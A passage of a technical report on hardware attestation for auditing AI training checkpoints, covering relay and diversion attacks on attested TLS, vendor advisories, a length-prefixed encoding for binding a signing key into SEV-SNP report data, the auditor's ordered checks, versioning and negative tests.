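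| Server's key exchange share | TLSLatch | A VM that attests a share from outside |
| TLS key and exported value | Cocos AI 0.9.0 | The TLS private key, and a VM that accepts an exported value from outside |

The last row shows that binding a report to a session does not replace a closed interface. An attacker who has a TLS connection with the auditor is one of its two endpoints, so they can compute the connection's exported value. If a service in the VM copies a caller's bytes into report data, the attacker can use it to get a signed report containing the matching hash.

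### Reaching the wrong genuine machine

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a, in which the server sends evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. They found that an attacker could divert the client to a different server, even if the evidence matches the connection. The evidence establishes the server's configuration and key, and that the evidence is fresh, but the client loses the usual check on who operates the server.

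Keeping the ordinary certificate restores that check, and Sheffer and colleagues recommend using both the certificate and attestation. Another remedy ties the evidence to a particular machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation sign the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier compares the identifier in the organisation's certificate with the one in the report or the manufacturer's certificates. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware in Sakurai's tests.

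Sakurai argues that this also addresses relays. If the evidence commits to the server's key, a relay works only if that key leaks. Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack could leak it, and that a well-guarded data centre prevents such attacks. This leaves out faulty software and undiscovered flaws in the protected environment. The predictable keys that Sardar and colleagues describe are a counterexample, since an attacker could compute one without physical access to the machine. The organisation's signature also has to come from someone the auditor trusts, which for a training company under audit means its cloud provider and not the company itself.

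### Published advisories

Vendors have confirmed weaknesses of this kind in several products since the start of 2025. The table leaves out findings that researchers had announced but vendors had not yet published.

| Published | Software | Weakness | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Contrast | Coordinator accepts an attacker's secret seed | 7.1 |
| March 2026 | Cocos AI | Evidence tied to the TLS key but not the connection (CVE-2026-33697) | 7.5 |
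| July 2026 | Contrast | Attestation open to relay attacks | 7.4 |
| August 2026 | Cocos AI, Intel TDX | Evidence can be tied to the wrong session | 9.1 |
| August 2026 | Cocos AI, AMD SEV-SNP | Verifier accepts missing report data | 9.1 |
| September 2026 | Privasys, five advisories | Certificates or quotes not tied to the TLS session | 7.4 each |

Privasys, which makes software for attested connections, published two further advisories that month, one on diversion and one on a gap between the time of check and the time of use. It has since moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium archived a vulnerable implementation of its own, and an earlier IETF draft on attested TLS was withdrawn by its authors.

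The severity scores are a poor guide to who could carry out an attack. The relay attack on the older Cocos AI design scored 7.5, although the attacker must first extract a private key from protected memory. Exploiting a verifier that ignores missing report data requires no such extraction, and that flaw's higher score reflects a simpler programming error.

In an older case, two signed statements were not tied to each other. Constellation, another Edgeless Systems product, tied the digest of a connection's public key to a machine's security chip but not to the chip's record of the software that had started. According to GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023), an insider at a cloud provider could intercept the setup of a new machine, initialise it themselves and impersonate it to join a machine under their control to a customer's cluster. Version 2.5.2 fixed this. SEV-SNP and TDX avoid this gap because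 one signature covers both report data and the measurement, but a system that adds a security chip or a separate token must itself tie the signed statements together.

### Choosing between the remedies

For the training job, the most useful measure is to let only the job submit report data through the attestation interface. Other programs in the VM then cannot imitate its labelled hash, and no service can submit a caller's bytes. The auditor's program does not have to change. Code reviewers must also establish that nothing else in the image can reach the interface, which is practical only if the image is small.

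Caller identifiers suit a VM that runs software from several teams or customers, where no single program can have exclusive access to the interface. They require a trusted component that can tell its callers apart and a verifier that can interpret its identifiers. This adds code to review, and a bug in it affects every application in the VM.

Session binding matters only while the auditor is connected to the job. The auditor of a finished run checks the published report against signatures on files. An attacker who forwards that report gains nothing without the checkpoint key, and an attacker who has the key can sign false checkpoints without forwarding a report. But if the auditor connects to the running job, for example to send confidential test data, the connection should have a separate report that commits to the value exported from that connection, under a separate label. The measured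 code should take that value from its own end of the connection and never from a caller.

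## A complete encoding for a checkpoint-signing key and the checks on it

Even if only the training job can submit report data, the auditor needs to know exactly which 64 bytes to expect. The format below is one complete encoding for the checkpoint key. It is an illustration, not a maintained standard, and other choices would be equally safe if the job and the auditor both used them. Aspens is the closest published example, but it does not record what each key is for.

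### Seven fields in a fixed order

The measured code writes seven fields in sequence, each preceded by its length in bits. It encodes the lengths with TupleHash's left_encode, so fields of up to 31 bytes have a two-byte prefix and the longer fields here have a three-byte prefix.

| Field | Type | Length | Sample value | Prefix | Bytes with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Constant text | 24 bytes | "com.example.attested-key" | 01 C0 | 26 |
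| Version | Number | 1 byte | 1 | 01 08 | 3 |
| Purpose | Constant text | 18 bytes | "checkpoint-signing" | 01 90 | 20 |
| Key | Ed25519 SPKI in DER | 44 bytes | 30 2A 30 05 06 03 2B 65 70 … | 02 01 60 | 47 |
| Job identifier | Letters, digits and hyphens | 1 to 31 bytes | "run-12" | 01 30 | 8 |
| Configuration hash | SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | Hash of the configuration file | 02 01 00 | 35 |
| Nonce | Random bytes, or empty | 32 bytes or 0 | Empty | 01 00 | 2 |

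With these sample values the hash input is 141 bytes long:

01 C0 "com.example.attested-key" 01 08 01 01 90 "checkpoint-signing" 02 01 60 [SPKI] 01 30 "run-12" 02 01 00 [configuration hash] 01 00

The job hashes it and submits the 64 raw bytes of the result:

report data = SHA-512(input)

If the auditor sends a nonce, the last field becomes 02 01 00 followed by the nonce's 32 bytes, and the input grows to 174 bytes. The job rejects a nonce of any other length, including an empty one, so an empty field always means that nobody sent a nonce.

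The job's simpler designs used SHA-256 and 32 zero bytes, which is just as safe if the verifier compares all 64 bytes. With SHA-512, a verifier that mistakenly compares only half the report data still checks 32 bytes of a digest that covers all seven fields.

A job with GPUs would use this SHA-512 digest as its context digest and derive the GPU nonce from it. It would then hash the digest together with the GPU reports and put that second hash into report data.

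### Proofs that two inputs cannot coincide

Because of the length prefixes, two different sets of field values can never give the same input, provided the encoder stops with an error when a value breaks the rules in the table.

*PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between AI agents, includes a proof of a similar property. One PCM key signs messages, grants of permission and notes on the state of a log, and the proof shows that no byte string can belong to two of these types. Messages and grants are canonical JSON objects with different values for the member "t". Notes contain line breaks, which canonical JSON never contains in raw form. The proof assumes strict parsers that reject duplicate names and integers too large to represent exactly. With length prefixes, the proof needs no such assumption about JSON.

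Software can check some of this reasoning. *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* (2020) describes how to derive a model from C code and pass it to CryptoVerif, a tool for proving properties of cryptographic protocols. CryptoVerif cannot handle concatenated strings, so the method replaces each one with an abstract encoder made of constants, variables and the variables' lengths. The method supports length fields but not separators. Aspens' four-byte lengths fit this form more directly than left_encode, whose prefixes vary in width. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) applies formal verification to CBOR parsers and encoders, which is relevant to a company that prefers CBOR.

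Most formal work on attestation concerns the protocols around the report. *PRA-TLS*, for example, cites analyses of attested TLS, SGX attestation, and the mechanisms in Arm CCA and Intel TDX. Such models usually treat H(a, b) as a function of two separate values, so they cannot be used to detect that a program joins "run-1" and "23" without marking the boundary between them.

### The auditor's checks, in order

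Before opening the company's files, the auditor writes down the expected measurement, version, purpose and job identifier, and the nonce if there was one. The checks then run in this order:

| Step | Check | What the auditor could wrongly accept without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The certificates lead from AMD's root to the VCEK, AMD has revoked none of them, and the VCEK signed the report | A "report" written on an ordinary computer, with any measurement and any report data |
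| 2 | The measurement matches the reviewed code | A genuine report from the company's own program, which hashed K_bad with the correct label |
| 3 | The policy forbids debugging, and the firmware is recent enough | A key that the host read from the VM's memory |
| 4 | The auditor rebuilds the hash input from the expected values and the published key | The login key's report, or another run's, published with fields that match it |
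| 5 | The SHA-512 hash of that input equals all 64 bytes of report data | K_bad, published beside the honest job's report |
| 6 | The auditor records the key for this purpose and this job only | The same key's signature on a checkpoint attributed to another run |
| 7 | The key signed a message containing the hash of these weights | Any model file placed beside a genuine report |

For step 1, the auditor must already have a trusted copy of AMD's root certificate. *AMD SEV-SNP* warns that a verifier that downloads the root each time could receive an attacker's certificate instead. The auditor has to read the chip identifier and firmware versions before checking the signature, because they determine which certificate to use. If someone has altered either value, the signature check will fail.

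In step 4, the key has to come from the company, since nobody else knows it. The configuration file may come from the company too, but the auditor must read it and decide whether its settings are acceptable. The auditor's program then computes the file's hash instead of copying a published one.

Sheffer and colleagues have a similar rule for their TLS binder. The receiver must compute the binder itself and abort the handshake if the value in the evidence differs. If a separate service checks the evidence, the receiver must pass it the binder. An auditor who uses an online service likewise has to give it the expected 64 bytes, or compare them with the bytes the service returns. Otherwise, the auditor may learn only that the report is genuine.

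The order of the checks matters because programs often act on partial results. A program that adds the key to its trusted list after step 2 and then crashes in step 5 has accepted a key that it never finished checking. If a program runs every check and waits for all the results before acting, the order doesn't affect its verdict.

### What to publish with the checkpoint

The message that the key signs in step 7 could use the same length prefixes and consist of a label such as "com.example.checkpoint", the job identifier, the training step, the hash of the weights and the hash of the previous message. The previous hash lets an auditor notice if the company omits a checkpoint in the middle of a run. *KNOX* (2026), a system for monitoring AI agents inside a TDX VM, similarly links its records of the agents' actions in a hash chain with sequence numbers.

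For someone with no connection to the company to repeat the checks years later, the company has to publish:

- the checkpoint, the signed messages up to that point, and their signatures;
- the attestation report as raw bytes, and the original GPU reports if there are any;
- the exact SPKI and the values of the other six fields;
- the configuration file whose hash is in the input;
- the certificates for the signing keys, and AMD's revocation list from that time;
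- the source code of the VM image, with instructions for building it;
- the specification of the encoding, with a sample input and its digest;
- independent evidence of when the report existed.

The hash input is easy to forget because the report looks complete without it. Takayama found a related gap while combining an IETF protocol for managing software in protected environments with SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP evidence. *Proposal to Carry Raw Report Data in TEEP Protocol messages* suggests an optional message field for the raw data behind the report.

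The source code is useful only if a stranger can build exactly the same image from it. The tool sev-snp-measure computes the expected measurement from the firmware, kernel, initial file system, kernel command line and number of virtual processors. A timestamp in a compiled file or a newer library version changes the measurement, so the company must pin every component and keep copies, since download sites may not last as long as the checkpoint.

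On TDX, the verifier also needs Intel's collateral, which is signed data about firmware versions and revoked certificates. Shade Agent Framework's *shade-attestation 0.1.1* stores the quote, the collateral and the event log together. Its checking function takes the verification time as an argument, so an auditor in 2031 can check a 2026 quote as of 2026. The auditor must not take that date from the company, because the company could pick a date before Intel reported a vulnerability.

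The date also matters if a signing key leaks. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret seed behind the VCEK from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, using only software. Anyone with a chip's seed can sign reports for any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware doesn't help. A report from such a chip that first appears in 2028 could be a forgery made that year. The company can show that the report is older by putting its hash in a public log or getting an independent timestamp for it when the job starts. An early date does not rule out every forgery, because someone else may have found the attack before Shen and Qin reported it to AMD in 2026.

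The company could also publish the verification program. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) attaches the checking code, or a reference to it, to the evidence, and the verifier runs that code in a sandbox. A later auditor would then not need to find old software that still runs. But a malicious program could approve anything, so the verifier also records the program's hash and any signer's key, and compares them with its own list. *TrustMee* also forbids the verifier to choose its policy based on what the program reports, because a program could otherwise label its evidence "TDX" and have the verifier judge it by the TDX rules.

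A signed list of a model's ingredients would be a simpler record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that produces such a list for each model, along with a signed record of the training process. The prototype signs everything with one key pair that the platform manages itself. This makes the signatures easier to check, but a verifier has to trust the platform's operator.

### Changing the version or the algorithm

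The version is always byte 28 of the input, counting from 0, because the label before it never changes. A version 2 input therefore differs from every version 1 input, whatever fields come later. But the version is hashed with the rest of the input, so the auditor cannot read it from the report. A program that tried every version it knew would let the sender choose the weakest one.

The measurement solves this problem. The auditor has reviewed the code and knows which version it writes, so they can keep a list that assigns one version to each accepted measurement. To retire version 1, the auditor stops accepting its measurements for runs that start after a certain date but still accepts them for older checkpoints.

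The job could move to ML-DSA-65 without a new version of the layout, because the SPKI identifies the algorithm. The prefix of the longer SPKI would become 02 3D B0, and the input would grow to 2,071 bytes without a nonce. The auditor would add ML-DSA-65 to the algorithms allowed for the new measurement, and older programs that require a 44-byte Ed25519 key would reject the new key. A move to P-256 would need version 2, with an eighth field for the exact signature scheme, because the usual P-256 SPKI does not specify one.

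Matter Labs' *Merge pull request #251 from matter-labs/pab/onchain-verification* shows a version change in practice. Matter Labs, which develops the blockchain system ZKsync, originally put a 33-byte public key in report data and filled the rest with zeros, without planning for later versions. The new format contains a 20-byte Ethereum address, 43 zero bytes and a final version byte set to 1. Old reports end in 0, so the software treats them as version 0. This works only because the old format left the last byte unused. If a hash had filled the field, the last byte could have had any value.

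In the new code, the signature check returns "false" for unknown versions, but the calling function tests only whether the check finished without an error. In that commit, a report with an unknown version therefore passes this step, and so does a well-formed signature from the wrong key.

A format change also makes old test data useless, because only real hardware can sign a new report. pbeza (2025) disabled a test that needed a quote in a new format, and in an August 2025 code review the reviewer asked for a fresh quote instead. The company should keep a signed sample report for every version that auditors still accept.

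### Negative tests

A test with a correct report shows that the verifier can accept one. The tests below check that it rejects everything else.

| Change | Required result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last byte of report data | Reject | Comparing only part of the field |
| Replace the second half of report data with zeros | Reject | Treating the second half as padding |
| Swap the configuration hash and a 32-byte nonce | Reject | Reading the fields in the wrong order |
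| Change byte 60 of the input from 70 to 6E, which turns the Ed25519 SPKI into an X25519 one | Reject | Hashing the raw key without its algorithm |
| Present a "storage-login" report with matching published fields | Reject | Taking the purpose from the sender |
| Leave out the final 01 00 | Reject | Treating a missing field like an empty one |
| Omit the nonce from the report after the auditor sent one | Reject | Skipping the nonce check when the field is empty |
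| Use version 0, 2 or 99 | Reject | Accepting unknown versions |
| Sign the checkpoint with another valid key | Reject | Losing the result of the signature check |
| Give the verifier no expected report data | Error | Skipping the comparison |
| Allow debugging in the policy | Reject | Ignoring the policy |

Several of these tests can pass for the wrong reason. If the tester changes the last byte of a real report, the signature check fails and the comparison never runs, so the tester should call the comparison function directly. Shade Agent Framework does this with an invented report containing 64 identical bytes of data, and then changes the first byte. A verifier that compared only the first half would still pass this test, so another test must change the last byte. The framework's tests also check that an empty list of permitted processors matches nothing.

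The purpose test requires either a real report made for another purpose or a test signing key that the verifier trusts only during tests. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a comparable experiment with an emulated security chip, which signed a quote covering the hash of an AI agent's result and a fresh nonce. When the experimenters presented a forged result with the same quote, the checking tool rejected it. An emulator is enough to test how software handles the bytes, though it cannot show that real hardware is secure.

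Whether a missing field differs from an empty one depends on the format. A unit test in Aspens confirms that a list containing one empty key encodes to the same 36 bytes as an empty list, which is deliberate because an empty key cannot verify anything. In the training job's format, an encoder that dropped the empty nonce would produce 139 bytes instead of 141, and its reports would fail the auditor's comparison.

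The more dangerous case is when the verifier has no expected value to compare against. A verifier published on docs.rs checks the software image's identifier only if the caller supplies an expected value, so a caller who forgets it gets no error. The interface by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues requires the caller to either provide the expected report data or explicitly mark it "not provided", so nobody can skip the comparison by forgetting a value.

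For the debugging test, the tester can set the relevant policy bit in an otherwise acceptable report and pass the report to the policy check. This is bit 19 in Debian's *abi.go*, a source file for reading SEV-SNP reports.

Both sides also need a shared sample of correct output. Aspens tests the encoding of a one-key list against fixed bytes, so its developers will notice if they change the encoding by accident. But its test of the final SHA-512 hash repeats the formula instead of comparing the result with a fixed digest, so a programmer's misreading of the specification could end up in both the code and the test. For the training job, two people should independently write the encoder from the specification, and the company should publish the sample input and digest only when their results agree.

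Finally, the tester can remove each check from the verifier in turn and rerun all the tests. If they all still pass, no test covers the removed check.
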